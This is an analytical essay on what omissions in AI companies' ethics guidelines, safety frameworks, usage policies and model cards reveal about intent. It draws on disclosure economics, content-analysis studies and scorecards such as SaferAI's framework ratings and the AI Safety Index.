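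Receivers who saw an A put the chance of a red urn at 0.82 on average when the A was the sender's only ball, and at 0.64 when the sender had chosen it from fifty. They allowed for the selection, but not enough. If every sender showed the best ball, about 99.5% of yellow urns would also produce an A from fifty balls, so the A would be almost no evidence of a red urn and the right answer would be about 0.5. Receivers remained too optimistic even though they learned the truth after every round.

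A minority of senders, however, avoided showing good balls that would mislead the receiver when the urn was yellow, although this cost them money. They made up 17% of senders in the version with fifty balls and room to show three.

A company that runs fifty safety tests and publishes the three most flattering results is like the sender with fifty balls. A reader who looks only for blanks in its report will find nothing wrong. Farina and colleagues point out that forcing senders to fill the available space hardly helps in such cases, since they fill it anyway. Knowing how many tests the company ran would be more useful.

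Reputation also affects how people read silence. In *When Public Signals Backfire*, Chen and Jin (2026) gave receivers a public signal that was correlated with the sender's secret. When the signal was favourable, senders disclosed less, and receivers guessed higher when senders stayed silent. The signal could even leave receivers less informed than they would have been without it. An AI company with a reputation for safety might be able to publish less without raising suspicion, while critics treat the same omission in a rival's document as a bad sign.

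### Withholding a fact and declining to promise

In all these experiments, the sender has information about something that already exists, such as a number or a ball. AI companies have such information too, including test results and internal rules, and the unravelling argument applies to it with the exceptions above. But their principles and safety frameworks consist largely of promises. Nobody can check OpenAI's promise not to deploy a model with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks at the time of publication, because the model may not exist yet. A company with nothing to hide may still leave out such a promise because its executives are undecided.

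The closest thing in economics is a warranty, which Grossman analyses in the same article. A used car might be worth $10,000 to the buyer if it runs and $4,000 if it breaks down. The seller cannot prove that the car is sound but can promise to pay $6,000 if it fails. The promise costs the seller $600 on average if the car has a 10% chance of breaking down and $3,000 if the chance is 50%. This full warranty leaves the buyer equally well off whether or not the car fails, so the buyer does not need to know its quality. The seller of a good car who offered a smaller warranty would have to cut the price by more than they saved on the warranty, because buyers dislike risk. Only a seller whose car is worse than buyers think could gain from offering less, so buyers should refuse anything less than a full warranty.

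Grossman's warranty has features that a promise about AI usually lacks, so this reasoning may not make a missing promise as damning as a missing fact. Both sides can see whether a car has broken down, whereas people can argue for years about whether a company "sufficiently minimised" a risk. The warranty also states its price in advance. Finally, the seller alone determines how likely a breakdown is, while an AI company's willingness to pause may depend on what its competitors and governments do.

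Grossman was surprised that sellers don't offer warranties more often. For example, firms that sell burglar alarms don't sell theft insurance. Doctors don't usually sell health insurance to their patients either, but few people conclude from this that their doctor is incompetent.

Legal exposure weakens the inference further. Suppose a public promise to pause dangerous training earns a company goodwill worth 3 (all numbers here are invented). A company that means to pause anyway loses 1 in flexibility by promising, while a company that means to press on would lose 5 in penalties or changed plans. Only the first company promises, so readers can infer from silence that a company means to press on. Now suppose the promise also exposes either company to legal risk worth 3, because a court might read its wording more strictly than its drafters intended. Promising would now leave even the first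 company worse off by 1, so both stay silent. The omission then has a likelihood ratio of 1, and readers learn nothing from it about which company means to pause.

Removing all enforcement would not solve the problem, because the second company could then make the promise without consequence. Both companies would make it, and readers would learn nothing from seeing it. A promise is most informative when breaking it has serious consequences and keeping it is easy, which requires precise wording and some way of checking. Farina and colleagues make a related point about factual claims, that penalties for lying depend on someone having the resources to verify what people say.

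Legal risk can also lead companies to disclose more facts. Grossman observes that where the law requires sellers to disclose everything material, buyers can sue over whatever sellers leave out, so sellers publish enormous amounts, some of it irrelevant. A cautious lawyer may therefore want a company to publish more test results and fewer commitments. A document with many facts and few promises may reflect this advice, regardless of what the executives plan to do.

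Comparing companies can partly separate caution from intent. METR found conditions for halting development in eight of the twelve published frameworks, so the legal risk evidently did not deter everyone. The other four companies can still cite caution, but they need to explain why they face more legal risk or are less willing to accept it. If none of the twelve frameworks had included such conditions, their absence from any one framework would be much weaker evidence of intent.

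Readers can also question the company directly. Grossman notes that a buyer who knows which few facts matter can ask the seller about them, and that the hard cases are those in which the buyer has no idea what to ask. Someone who has noticed a missing promise knows what to ask about, but asking the company to make the promise may only produce a refusal on legal advice. It is better to ask about existing facts, such as whether the company has an internal rule on pausing, who can overrule that rule and whether anyone has used the rule. The company knows the answers and could let an outside auditor confirm them at little cost, so if it still doesn't answer, the unravelling argument has some force.

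## Content analysis of AI ethics guidelines

Content analysis is a standard method social scientists use to find what a set of documents leaves out. Readers sort the contents of the documents into categories, following written rules, and then count the results. From 2018 onwards, researchers applied the method to the AI ethics guidelines that companies, governments and campaign groups were publishing in large numbers. Some concluded that the gaps in company guidelines served commercial interests.

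### From documents to counts

For *AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors*, Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues (2021) selected 112 of 224 candidate documents, all published between January 2016 and July 2019: 54 from governments and international bodies, 32 from non-governmental organisations (NGOs) and 26 from the private sector. They excluded texts about a single application, such as self-driving cars, and texts about data or technology in general. Such exclusions can create omissions, because a company that keeps its privacy rules in a separate data policy will seem to care less about privacy than it does.

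The next step is to choose the unit of text to score, which can be a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a whole document. Schiff and colleagues scored whole documents, so a topic counted as present if it came up anywhere in the document.

They then wrote a codebook, a set of rules for classifying the text, that covered 25 ethics topics. Each topic scored 0 if it was absent, 1 if the document mentioned it in passing and 2 if the document discussed it substantively. A topic scored 2 if it had its own section or principle, or if the document did at least two of three things: define it, explain its importance or recommend action. A single clear sentence in a one-page document could also score 2, so that short texts were not marked down for lacking depth.

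Two people coded each document separately, and one person coded all 112. They recorded a topic only where the wording was explicit. For example, a statement that AI may harm some groups more than others counted as "inequality", but it counted as "vulnerable populations" only if the text named such a group. This strict rule stops coders from reading their own concerns into vague language, but it also marks more topics as absent than a looser rule would.

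The two coders spent more than 40 hours discussing their disagreements. Discussion settles the scores but doesn't show how closely two people working alone would have agreed. Many studies therefore report a coefficient such as Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Raw agreement percentages can be very misleading for rare topics, which are the ones that matter in a search for omissions.

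Suppose two coders read 100 documents and each finds a topic in five of them, but only two documents are on both lists. They agree on 94 documents, mostly because both marked 92 as lacking the topic. Alpha is only about 0.37, far below the 0.8 that researchers conventionally want. The coders can say that the topic is rare, but neither should be very confident that a particular company left it out.

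Finally, Schiff and colleagues counted how many of the 25 topics each document covered, which they called its ethical breadth, and compared the averages for the three sectors.

### What a keyword count misses

Software can count words much faster than people can. *Linking Artificial Intelligence Principles* (Zeng, Lu and Huangfu, 2018) used software to count keywords for ten topics in 27 sets of principles. The keywords for fairness were "fairness", "justice", "bias", "discrimination" and "prejudice", and the paper treated a document as covering fairness if any of them appeared.

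If a document promises "fair treatment for every user" but uses none of the five words on the search list for fairness, the search will wrongly record that it omits fairness. To fix this, Zeng and colleagues added words that news articles use in similar ways, including "fair", "fairer", "unfair" and "unfairness". The longer lists found significantly more topics in the same documents, which showed that some of the recorded omissions were only gaps in the original lists.

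Human coders can avoid many of these errors because a codebook can group different expressions of one idea. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) put explainability, interpretability and disclosure under transparency, and the environment and energy under sustainability. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, searched technical reports from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek for words connected with responsible AI and found no instance of "sustainable" or related words. A search for "sustain" would miss a paragraph about the electricity a model consumes, which the codebook of Jobin and colleagues would count as sustainability.

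Word counts can also include topics that a document doesn't discuss. Zeng and colleagues give the example of "race", which refers to an arms race in one document and a ground of discrimination in another. Aaronson and Moreno counted "repurpose" as a mention of purpose and "account" as a mention of accountability. Such false matches can hide real omissions. They also partly offset missed topics in the total, so the total may look plausible even when the results for individual topics are wrong.

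Aaronson and Moreno found 391 relevant words among 97,854, or about 0.4%, and no mention of human rights or the public interest. They accept that companies don't write technical reports to explain their sense of responsibility, which makes the low figure hard to interpret. A report on how engineers trained a model would probably contain few such words whatever the company's values.

### What the early guidelines left out

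The largest early studies found considerable agreement on a few principles and very little attention to others. Jobin and colleagues collected 84 documents up to April 2019, of which 19 came from private companies, and sorted their contents into eleven principles. No principle appeared in all 84. Transparency was the most common, with 73, followed by justice and fairness with 68, and avoiding harm and responsibility with 60 each. Sustainability appeared in 14, dignity in 13 and solidarity in six.

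A guideline could cover a principle and still omit measures that others proposed for it. On transparency, technical solutions came mostly from the private sector, while proposals for audits came mainly from data protection offices and non-profit organisations. A company text that promised transparency but didn't mention audits would still have counted as covering the principle.

Hagendorff (2019), in *The Ethics of AI Ethics*, checked 21 prominent guidelines for 22 issues. An issue counted only if a guideline gave it at least a paragraph, except in guidelines that consisted entirely of brief mentions. Privacy, accountability and fairness each appeared in 17 guidelines. Only two discussed protecting whistleblowers, and only one covered the hidden costs of AI, such as energy use and the poorly paid work of labelling training data. Hagendorff found no discussion of machine consciousness, industry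 funding of university research or existential threats.

The last of these findings is open to question. The 21 guidelines include OpenAI's Charter, which is about artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most tasks). They also include the 2017 Asilomar principles, which Zeng and colleagues cite for their caution about AI systems that improve themselves. Whether such passages count as discussing an existential threat depends on how strict the coder's criteria are.

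Schiff and colleagues provide the best comparison between sectors. Company texts covered 12 of the study's 25 topics on average, against 15.5 for NGOs and 16.6 for governments. NGOs gave more attention than companies to accountability, misuse and misinformation, while governments stressed unemployment and economic growth. Only one in five company texts gave any law more than a cursory mention. A single organisation or a small closed group produced about three quarters of company texts, while three quarters of government texts had wider participation.

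*Whose Side are Ethics Codes On?* (Washington and Kuo, 2020) compares five corporate codes with ten from professional and research bodies. A team of seven read all fifteen closely, and the researchers then checked their impressions with word counts. "Consumer", "customer" and "client" appeared 122 times in the corporate codes and 27 times in the others. The two groups of codes were similar in total length, so the corporate rate was about five times as high. Washington and Kuo argue that these companies treated their customers as if they were the whole of society, and so overlooked vulnerable people who might need protection from the technology. They also found that the codes in both groups were vague about who would be responsible for preventing harm.

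The data broker Acxiom may account for much of the corporate figure. It used "consumer" the most of the five companies, and a company that sells information about consumers would find it hard to avoid the word.

### OpenAI's vocabulary since 2015

These studies examined many organisations once. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) instead followed one organisation, OpenAI, from December 2015 to July 2025. They examined 424 articles on its website and 180 research publications, combining word counts with close reading of the texts that used the word "ethics" or a variant of it.

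Only 16 of the 424 articles mentioned ethics, and 11 of those used the word once. The article that used it most announced the appointment of a chief compliance officer whose previous job title contained the word. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven mentioned ethics in the text. By contrast, "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times in 2024.

Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI increasingly omits ethical vocabulary, and they call this "ethics washing", the use of ethical language for reputation without any real constraint. Their own figures only partly support the word "increasingly". The keyword "ethics" did not appear in the website articles from 2015 to 2018, and it peaked at seven mentions in 2024. OpenAI never used this vocabulary much, so it can't have removed it. Ethics did become rarer relative to safety, which rose from 24 mentions in 2021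 to 687 in 2024. These are raw totals, so a year with more or longer articles will have more of nearly every word.

It is also unclear how much of ethics OpenAI leaves out. Jobin and colleagues count safety under the ethical principle of avoiding harm, so by their codebook OpenAI constantly discusses at least one part of ethics. Wilfley and colleagues are more convincing when they argue that questions of justice get little space compared with technical risk. They report that words such as "bias" and "discrimination" seldom appeared with "ethics", and that OpenAI mostly treated these issues as technical or reputational problems.

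A word count over time can easily make a company seem to have dropped a topic when it hasn't. "Policy" appeared 143 times in OpenAI's website articles of 2017 and only 27 times in those of 2019. Wilfley and colleagues looked at the surrounding phrases and noticed that most of the early uses were technical. In reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by trial and error, a "policy" is the rule by which a system chooses its actions. The drop therefore doesn't show that OpenAI lost interest in government.

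OpenAI's vocabulary also depended on its audience. Ethical words appeared in 17.2% of its research publications and 3.8% of its website articles. Two of the three publications that used them most had co-authors from outside the company. OpenAI could therefore omit ethics from one kind of document while discussing it in another kind from the same period.

### Who chooses the checklist

In all of this work, a different checklist would have produced different omissions.

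Jobin and colleagues built their categories mainly by grouping what they found in the documents. This keeps the analyst's own preoccupations under some control, and it can show that a topic such as solidarity is rare. But a topic that every organisation has ignored never gets a category, so the method can't detect its absence. Schiff and colleagues also started from documents, adding their own knowledge of the field, and they later accepted that they should perhaps have included research ethics.

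Hagendorff drew on wider debates about AI to identify gaps in the guidelines, such as machine consciousness and the funding of universities. This approach can reveal a blind spot that all the guidelines share, but the list of possible gaps has no natural end, and a scholar with other interests would have named different ones.

Another approach is to ask the people the technology affects. Washington and Kuo drew on interviews with 30 community organisers, who spoke about surveillance, consent and online harassment. One, who campaigns against caste oppression, described how Twitter apologised after its chief executive posed with a poster criticising the caste system. These accounts give a good independent reason to expect certain topics in an ethics code. They are weaker evidence about the fifteen codes in the study, because several of the organisers criticised Twitter and Facebook, which had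 not published codes.

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) used 1,901 incidents in which AI had caused harm as its checklist, and checked whether the companies responsible had warned of that type of risk. It looked for these warnings in companies' filings with the American securities regulator, not in ethics guidelines. Two AI models did most of the coding. On a sample of 100 incidents, the main model agreed closely with a human coder, scoring 0.92 on a scale similar to Krippendorff's alpha.

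In half of the incidents, the company did not disclose the type of risk involved, either before the event or in its next report. The figure was 33% for system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but 98% for harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In one case, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60 to 80%. The filings that its parent company, Alphabet, made just before and after did not cover that kind of harm. But Alphabet had disclosed the type of risk involved when Google's chatbot told a student to die.

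An incident is a much better reason to expect a company to mention a topic than an analyst's sense of what matters. But the result still depends on how finely the researchers divide the subject. Companies had missed 50% of the incidents when the researchers used 24 risk types, 42% when they used seven broader categories, and 26% when they accepted a warning about any AI harm. Anyone who claims that a company "failed to mention" a risk should therefore always say how broad the category is. The same applies to Schiff and colleagues' 25 topics and Zeng and colleagues' ten.

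### From a gap to a motive

Several of these authors explain the gaps by what companies stand to gain. Hagendorff observes that the most common issues, such as privacy and fairness, are those for which engineers have found or can look for technical fixes. Schiff and colleagues make a similar point about companies in particular. If the problem is a biased algorithm, the company can offer to repair it without anyone having to ask whether its business model is partly to blame.

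Research on measurement offers some support for this. *Measuring What Matters* (2025) covers 791 measures for evaluating AI systems against ethical principles, and about 90% of them concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust. Seven other principles share most of the remainder, including dignity, solidarity and sustainability, the three that guidelines mention least. However, the match between measures and mentions is far from perfect. Responsibility and avoiding harm are also among the seven, yet each appears in 60 of the 84 guidelines that Jobin and colleagues read. Trust has many measures but appears in only 28. Where measures and mentions do match, the guidelines may have come first and prompted researchers to develop the measures.

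The commercial explanation is also rather too flexible. Zeng and colleagues found that corporations mentioned privacy and security relatively little, and suggested that these subjects were too sensitive for them. Hagendorff argues that privacy is popular because it has technical solutions. A company could therefore be said to favour an easy problem if it discusses privacy and to avoid an awkward one if it doesn't, so neither choice is evidence of a commercial motive. Zeng and colleagues themselves warn that low coverage may simply reflect a different choice of emphasis.

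Existential risk is a useful test because it was among the least discussed topics across Schiff and colleagues' whole collection, including the documents from governments and campaign groups, which had no AI products to protect. Schiff and colleagues suggest that drafters saw the subject as too distant, and most of the documents that did raise it called the risk uncertain or unrealistic. Hagendorff found no discussion of it in the principles of Google, Microsoft or DeepMind. All three names are now on safety frameworks about catastrophic risks, so their silence in the 2010s was a poor guide to whether they would later take up the subject.

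Length may also explain omissions, since short texts leave more out. The private-sector texts that Schiff and colleagues read averaged 14 pages, compared with 46 for NGOs and 39 for governments. Schiff and colleagues also found that documents from all three sectors discussed the topics they covered in similar depth.

Hagendorff gives the number of words in each guideline, which allows a rough comparison between texts of similar length:

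| Industry text | Words | Issues covered | Text from outside industry | Words | Issues covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's principles | 882 | 6 | Asilomar principles | 646 | 12 |
| Partnership on AI's tenets | 1,481 | 8 | Principles from a research community on algorithmic fairness | 1,359 | 5 |
| IBM's guide for designers | 4,488 | 6 | Montréal Declaration | 4,754 | 11 |

Length alone doesn't determine how many issues a text covers, since the Asilomar principles cover twice as many as Google's in fewer words. But the middle pair shows the opposite pattern, and the purpose of a text seems to matter as much as who wrote it. IBM wrote for designers and developers, who need detailed advice on a few problems. The Montréal Declaration addressed a whole society, and the fairness researchers wrote about their own specialism.

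Sorting documents into sectors also involves judgement. Hagendorff reports that industry guidelines covered 9.1 issues on average and scientific ones 10.5, a small difference. But the industry group includes two very long reports, covering 14 and 18 issues, from the IEEE, a professional association of engineers. Without them, the industry average falls to 6.8.

Comparing sectors can show whether a gap is peculiar to companies. If NGOs and governments omit a topic just as often, the omission is very weak evidence of commercial motives. If companies omit it far more often, the cause may be profit, but it may also be shorter documents, a different audience, a closed drafting process or a narrower idea of what the organisation is responsible for. A government, for example, may discuss unemployment because it pays unemployment benefits. The comparison can't separate these causes, because companies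 differ from governments and NGOs in all of them at once.

Comparing company and NGO texts gives a rough idea of how strongly an average omission counts as evidence of a commercial motive. Company texts left out 13 of the 25 topics, or 52%, and NGO texts left out 38%. If a reader assumes that companies have a commercial motive and NGOs don't, the likelihood ratio for a missing topic is 0.52 divided by 0.38, or about 1.4. That would raise a prior probability of 0.2 to only about 0.25, and part of the increase comes from the difference in length between the two groups' texts. The ratio could be much higher for a particular topic, so a critic should quote the figures for that topic rather than for guidelines in general.

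Comparisons within one company remove some of the other explanations. Allmendinger and colleagues found that Alphabet had warned in advance of the type of risk involved in 66% of its system failures but in none of its harms to society. Both figures come from the same kind of document, so neither Alphabet's general caution nor the length of its filings can easily account for the difference. The purpose of the filings still can, because the law requires companies to tell investors about risks that matter to them, and harm to the public often costs a company nothing. Allmendinger and colleagues cannot tell whether these harms cost the companies nothing or whether the companies concealed a cost.

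Companies began to mention some harms that they had previously left out. Before 2024, they failed to disclose the type of risk in 85% of incidents involving discrimination or toxic content that affected whole groups. Since then, the figure has been 3%. The change followed the release of ChatGPT and coincided with new European rules, and the researchers could not separate their effects. Companies may have hidden the problem until they came under pressure, but the change would fit equally well if the risk had only recently become large enough to report.

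Schiff and colleagues suggest interviewing the people who wrote the documents to better understand their motives. Drafters may know whether they discussed a topic and rejected it or never thought of it. A content analysis can't distinguish these cases because the topic is absent from the document in both.

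## Scoring what safety frameworks and usage policies lack

Ethics guidelines consist mostly of broad values, so researchers can record little more than whether a topic comes up. Safety frameworks and usage policies contain specific rules, so researchers can also ask how complete and firm each rule is.

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published safety frameworks in a study at SaferAI, a non-profit that rates AI companies' risk management. They marked each company on 65 criteria and gave their reasoning for each of the 780 marks.

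Stelling and colleagues adapted most of the criteria from established practice in fields outside AI, such as nuclear power and aviation. They grouped the criteria into four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance (who decides and who checks). Marks run from 0% to 100%, and a firm "we will" earns more than "we may consider".

### From a sentence to a score

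One criterion concerns open-ended red teaming, in which experts attack a model without a fixed list of dangers, to look for ones nobody foresaw. For full marks, a company must commit to doing this internally before it releases a model. It must also describe the team's time, resources and access, and explain why the team has the right expertise.

Amazon writes in its framework that it is building a network of red teamers, whom it calls "critical in surfacing early insights into emerging critical capabilities". Stelling and colleagues gave this passage 10%, the score for something a company barely acknowledges. In their view, it shows some awareness that red teamers discover new things but doesn't commit Amazon to searching for unknown risks.

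This criterion makes up 70% of the mark for finding unknown risks, and similar work by outsiders makes up the other 30%. Finding unknown risks counts for 20% of risk identification, which makes up a quarter of the overall score. Amazon's sentence therefore adds 0.35 percentage points to its overall score of 18%, and full marks on this criterion would have added 3.5. Readers can't tell from an overall score which commitments a company left out.

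Another reader might have given Amazon's sentence 0% or 25%. One researcher first marked three of the areas, another marked governance, and two more reviewed all the marks. The team then resolved most of its disagreements. As in Schiff and colleagues' study, the final marks don't show how large those disagreements were.

### The peer ceiling

Anthropic scored highest overall, at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in an industry so much younger than aviation. They therefore also calculated a *peer ceiling*, the score a company would get if it matched the highest mark any of the twelve had earned on each criterion.

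Risk culture is a simple example of the calculation because its three criteria count equally. The best mark for a strong commitment from company leaders is 50%, which several companies share. NVIDIA has the best mark for making staff aware of risk, 75%, and Anthropic and G42 have the best mark for letting staff raise concerns, 90%. These three marks average 72%, although no single company scores above 63% for risk culture. The same calculation across all 65 criteria, with their weights, gives a ceiling of 54%, three times the median.

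If no company has adopted a practice, any company can say that the practice is impractical or that nobody had thought of it. Both excuses are weaker once a rival has published a commitment to it.

The number of rivals that have adopted a practice also matters, but the peer ceiling doesn't reflect it. Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for having a risk committee of senior managers, while G42 scored 90%. Only two, xAI and Naver, scored zero for specifying security measures against the theft of their models. Suppose a company with a bad motive would certainly omit either item, and an innocent company would omit it as often as these twelve do. The likelihood ratio is then 1 divided by 9/12, or about 1.3, for the committee and 1 divided by 2/12, or 6, for the security measures. A missing committee would raise a prior probability of 0.2 to 0.25, and missing security measures would raise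 it to 0.6.

These figures favour the critic, because a bad motive rarely makes an omission certain. The ceiling may also be somewhat too high, because taking the best of twelve marks on each criterion tends to pick out marks that were generous. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best mark went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability. They suggest that such companies may face less pressure to do what they write, which makes ambitious promises easier to publish. The study also discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, and G42 sets the ceiling on several criteria.

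### Gaps that nearly every company shares

Nine of the twelve companies scored zero for processes to find unknown risks, and Amazon, G42 and NVIDIA scored only 10%. No company states how much risk it will accept in terms of both probability and severity. OpenAI comes fairly close by defining severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it doesn't say what probability of such harm it would tolerate. The median score for measures against losing control of a model is 6%, because companies mostly describe research they intend to do. Seven companies scored zero on internal audit.

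Stelling and colleagues offer two explanations for low scores. In governance, the ceiling is 75% and the median is 20%, so good practices exist but most companies haven't adopted them. In risk analysis, the ceiling is only 39%, and companies may be waiting for methods that don't exist yet.

The second explanation doesn't cover every shared gap. None of the twelve companies promises to let outside evaluators write their reports without interference, though such a promise needs no scientific advance. Legal caution or a wish to control bad news could explain the omission. Comparing the companies can't distinguish these motives, because none made the promise.

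Companies rarely explain what their frameworks omit, but Cohere does in one case. It declines to cover radiological and nuclear risks, or models that act autonomously and copy themselves, because it says research on these dangers is still immature. Stelling and colleagues gave the explanation only 10%, but it shows that Cohere knew about these topics and chose to leave them out, which is usually unclear when a framework omits something.

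### What a zero means

A framework gets the lowest score on any criterion it does not mention. The definition of that score adds that there is "no evidence that the Provider has considered or addressed this aspect", but this is true only of the framework itself. SaferAI's first assessment, in 2024, covered all of a company's public documents. Stelling and colleagues searched only the framework because some companies publish far more than others, so a commitment that a company has moved to another document counts as missing.

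Stelling and colleagues' notes contain evidence that companies had considered topics on which they scored zero. Anthropic scored zero for finding unknown risks, although its researchers had described open-ended red teaming in a 2022 paper. Stelling and colleagues gave no credit for the paper because Anthropic might have stopped the work since. OpenAI had plainly considered the topic too, since the first version of its framework included a dedicated effort to identify new categories of risk. It scored zero because it had removed that effort from the framework.

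A company can score zero on a topic it does mention. xAI wrote that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards" and scored zero on security measures because it gave no details. Reviewers also apply different thresholds. METR counted eight frameworks with conditions for halting development, while Stelling and colleagues gave eleven companies more than zero on a similar criterion, but only four of them scored 50% or more.

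Stelling and colleagues caution that a company may do more or less than it writes, so a careful company with a thin document would score too low, and one that ignores its detailed promises would score too high. They still argue that a low score means the framework, taken at face value, probably describes inadequate risk management. This seems fair, because a company could reasonably put these practices in writing. But it is a judgement about the document, and a zero does not even show that anyone at the company knowingly left something out.

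### Two frameworks that changed during the study

xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were marking them. In a draft of February 2025, xAI committed itself to having outside red teams test its safeguards. In the final version that August, it said only that it might show vetted outsiders unredacted copies of its publications. The promise of testing is a removal. xAI also weakened its wording, changing "would" to "may" in several places, and a commitment to notify law enforcement immediately became "we may notify".

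The final version also lacked the draft's specific capability thresholds. xAI had released Grok 4 in July, between the two versions, and the model's results on cybersecurity tests exceeded the draft thresholds. The timing suggests that xAI may have dropped the thresholds for that reason, though companies publish drafts partly to find out which thresholds are workable.

Google DeepMind made the definitions in its safety framework less exact. Version 2.0 defined one danger level for AI that automates AI research as a substantial acceleration of progress, for example to twice the rate of 2020 to 2024. Version 3.0 changed this to a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". Google DeepMind also replaced the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function" and added a provision for judging risk relative to what competitors do. Such changes are hard to track, even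 for specialists. In their summary, Stelling and colleagues still praise Google DeepMind for the three councils that the newer version no longer names.

The paper's tables list only changes that lowered a company's marks, so they are not a full account of either revision. The paper also gives Anthropic as a counterexample on openness, because the company published its reasons when it dropped its unilateral pause commitment in February 2026. Anthropic's score of 34% is for the earlier version, from May 2025, so it doesn't reflect that change.

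### Asking the companies

Asking a company is the simplest way to find out whether it does something its framework omits. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) combines such questions with public evidence. The institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, sent a 35-question survey to nine companies in April 2026. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators, and seven outside experts used that evidence to grade the companies in six areas. Anthropic received the highest overall grade, a C+, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

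The institute admits that companies control what they disclose, which makes it hard to tell poor transparency from poor strategy and practice. It chose its indicators with this in mind. For example, it does not assess how much companies spend on protecting their models from theft, because they rarely publish the figure.

A survey can show whether a company that leaves a practice out of its framework has the practice anyway. Sixteen of the survey's questions are about whistleblowing. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta's framework zero for procedures that let staff raise concerns. The Future of Life Institute, which had Meta's survey answers as well as public evidence, judged Meta's whistleblowing policy to be of reasonable quality. Unless Meta wrote the policy in the months between the two assessments, it got the zero because its framework left out a policy it already had.

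The institute also reports that Meta had enforced a non-disparagement agreement and suppressed dissent in other ways. In its account, Meta's conduct fell short of its written policy, which was better than its framework suggested. A survey could easily miss that kind of problem. The institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It does ask for some facts that an auditor could check, such as whether a company has financial ties to the outside experts who test its models.

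Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered the survey and took the top five places. Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer and took the bottom four. Not answering can itself lower a company's score, because the index counts taking part in the survey as one of its indicators and the experts have less evidence on the other indicators. The ranking therefore doesn't show that the four companies had the most to hide. Z.ai also scored barely higher than Alibaba Cloud overall, at 0.88 compared with 0.87.

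### Why the rankings disagree

Five companies appear in both assessments:

| Company | Stelling and colleagues, overall | Future of Life Institute, safety framework | Future of Life Institute, overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B- | C+ |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | C |
| Meta | 21% | C- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | C |
| xAI | 16% | D | F |

The order is the same except for Meta and Google DeepMind. A third scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that they scored only the explicit commitments in frameworks, where Meta was more specific about how disasters might happen and how it would monitor released models. The other assessments also gave credit for things like published safety research.

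This explains much of the difference in overall scores, but the Future of Life Institute also put Google DeepMind ahead on safety frameworks alone, using SaferAI's list of indicators. The institute's experts worked from later evidence and credited Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models to its framework. They could also decide how much each indicator mattered.

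The order of two companies' overall scores can depend on how much weight each area gets. In Stelling and colleagues' study, Meta scored 23%, 27%, 20% and 15% on the four areas, and Google DeepMind scored 22%, 21%, 27% and 12%. With equal weights, Meta is slightly ahead. If the third area, reducing risks, counted double, Google DeepMind would lead by 21.8% to 21%. People can reasonably disagree about whether it should count double, so the order of these two companies doesn't support a claim about either one's intentions.

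The rankings also differ in how they treat companies without a framework. Cohere published a framework and came last among the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, so Stelling and colleagues did not score it, whereas the Future of Life Institute gave it an F for safety frameworks.

### Prohibitions that some developers leave out

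Usage policies seem easier to compare, because a prohibition is usually either listed or not. In *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models*, Klyman (2024) went line by line through the policies that 30 developers had in place in April 2024, found 127 distinct prohibitions, and recorded which developers had each one. Klyman counted a developer as having a prohibition only if its policy's wording was nearly identical to the category's.

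Anthropic had 69 of the 127, OpenAI and Cohere had 46 each, and the Technology Innovation Institute in the United Arab Emirates had six. Nine developers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, banned political uses such as campaigning and lobbying, but Amazon, Google and Meta did not. Seven, including Amazon and Meta but not Google, explicitly banned weapons-related content. Only Character.AI, Cohere, Meta and Mistral explicitly banned content that promotes eating disorders.

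Some omissions are very weak evidence of intent. Nine of the 30 policies did not explicitly ban material that harms or sexually abuses children, but all 30 banned illegal content in general, which covers such material. The omission therefore does not suggest that those nine developers meant to allow it. An omission is stronger evidence of a developer's priorities when the use is legal, as political campaigning normally is.

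A longer list of prohibitions is not necessarily a stricter policy. Developers who let anyone download their models had 24.5 prohibitions on average, compared with 20 for those who kept their models on their own servers. Klyman suggests that prohibitions may be less of a burden for developers who release their models, since they often can't enforce them.

Other developers had no usage policy for particular models. Klyman gives several possible reasons, including that the model was meant only for research, that it was released in a hurry, or that the developer wanted to attract business customers whose lawyers dislike restrictions. Commercial customers may also have accepted restrictions in private contracts, in which case the public may wrongly believe there are none.

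Sometimes a usage policy exists but the model's own documents do not mention it. In *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models. They found usage policies for 106, or 21.2%. They did not count Alibaba's policy for its Qwen models, because neither the licences nor the model cards (the descriptions published with each model) refer to it. Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, so including them would nearly double the figure, to about 40%.

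Chae and colleagues had a good reason to leave them out. They wanted to know whether the rules could bind users, and US courts are generally reluctant to enforce terms that people had no notice of. But the blank would mislead a reader interested in Alibaba's intent, because Alibaba did write a policy. The omissions across nearly a hundred Qwen models also probably reflect one company habit rather than separate decisions, since Chae and colleagues found that the content of model cards varied mainly with the developer and had almost nothing to do with a model's popularity.

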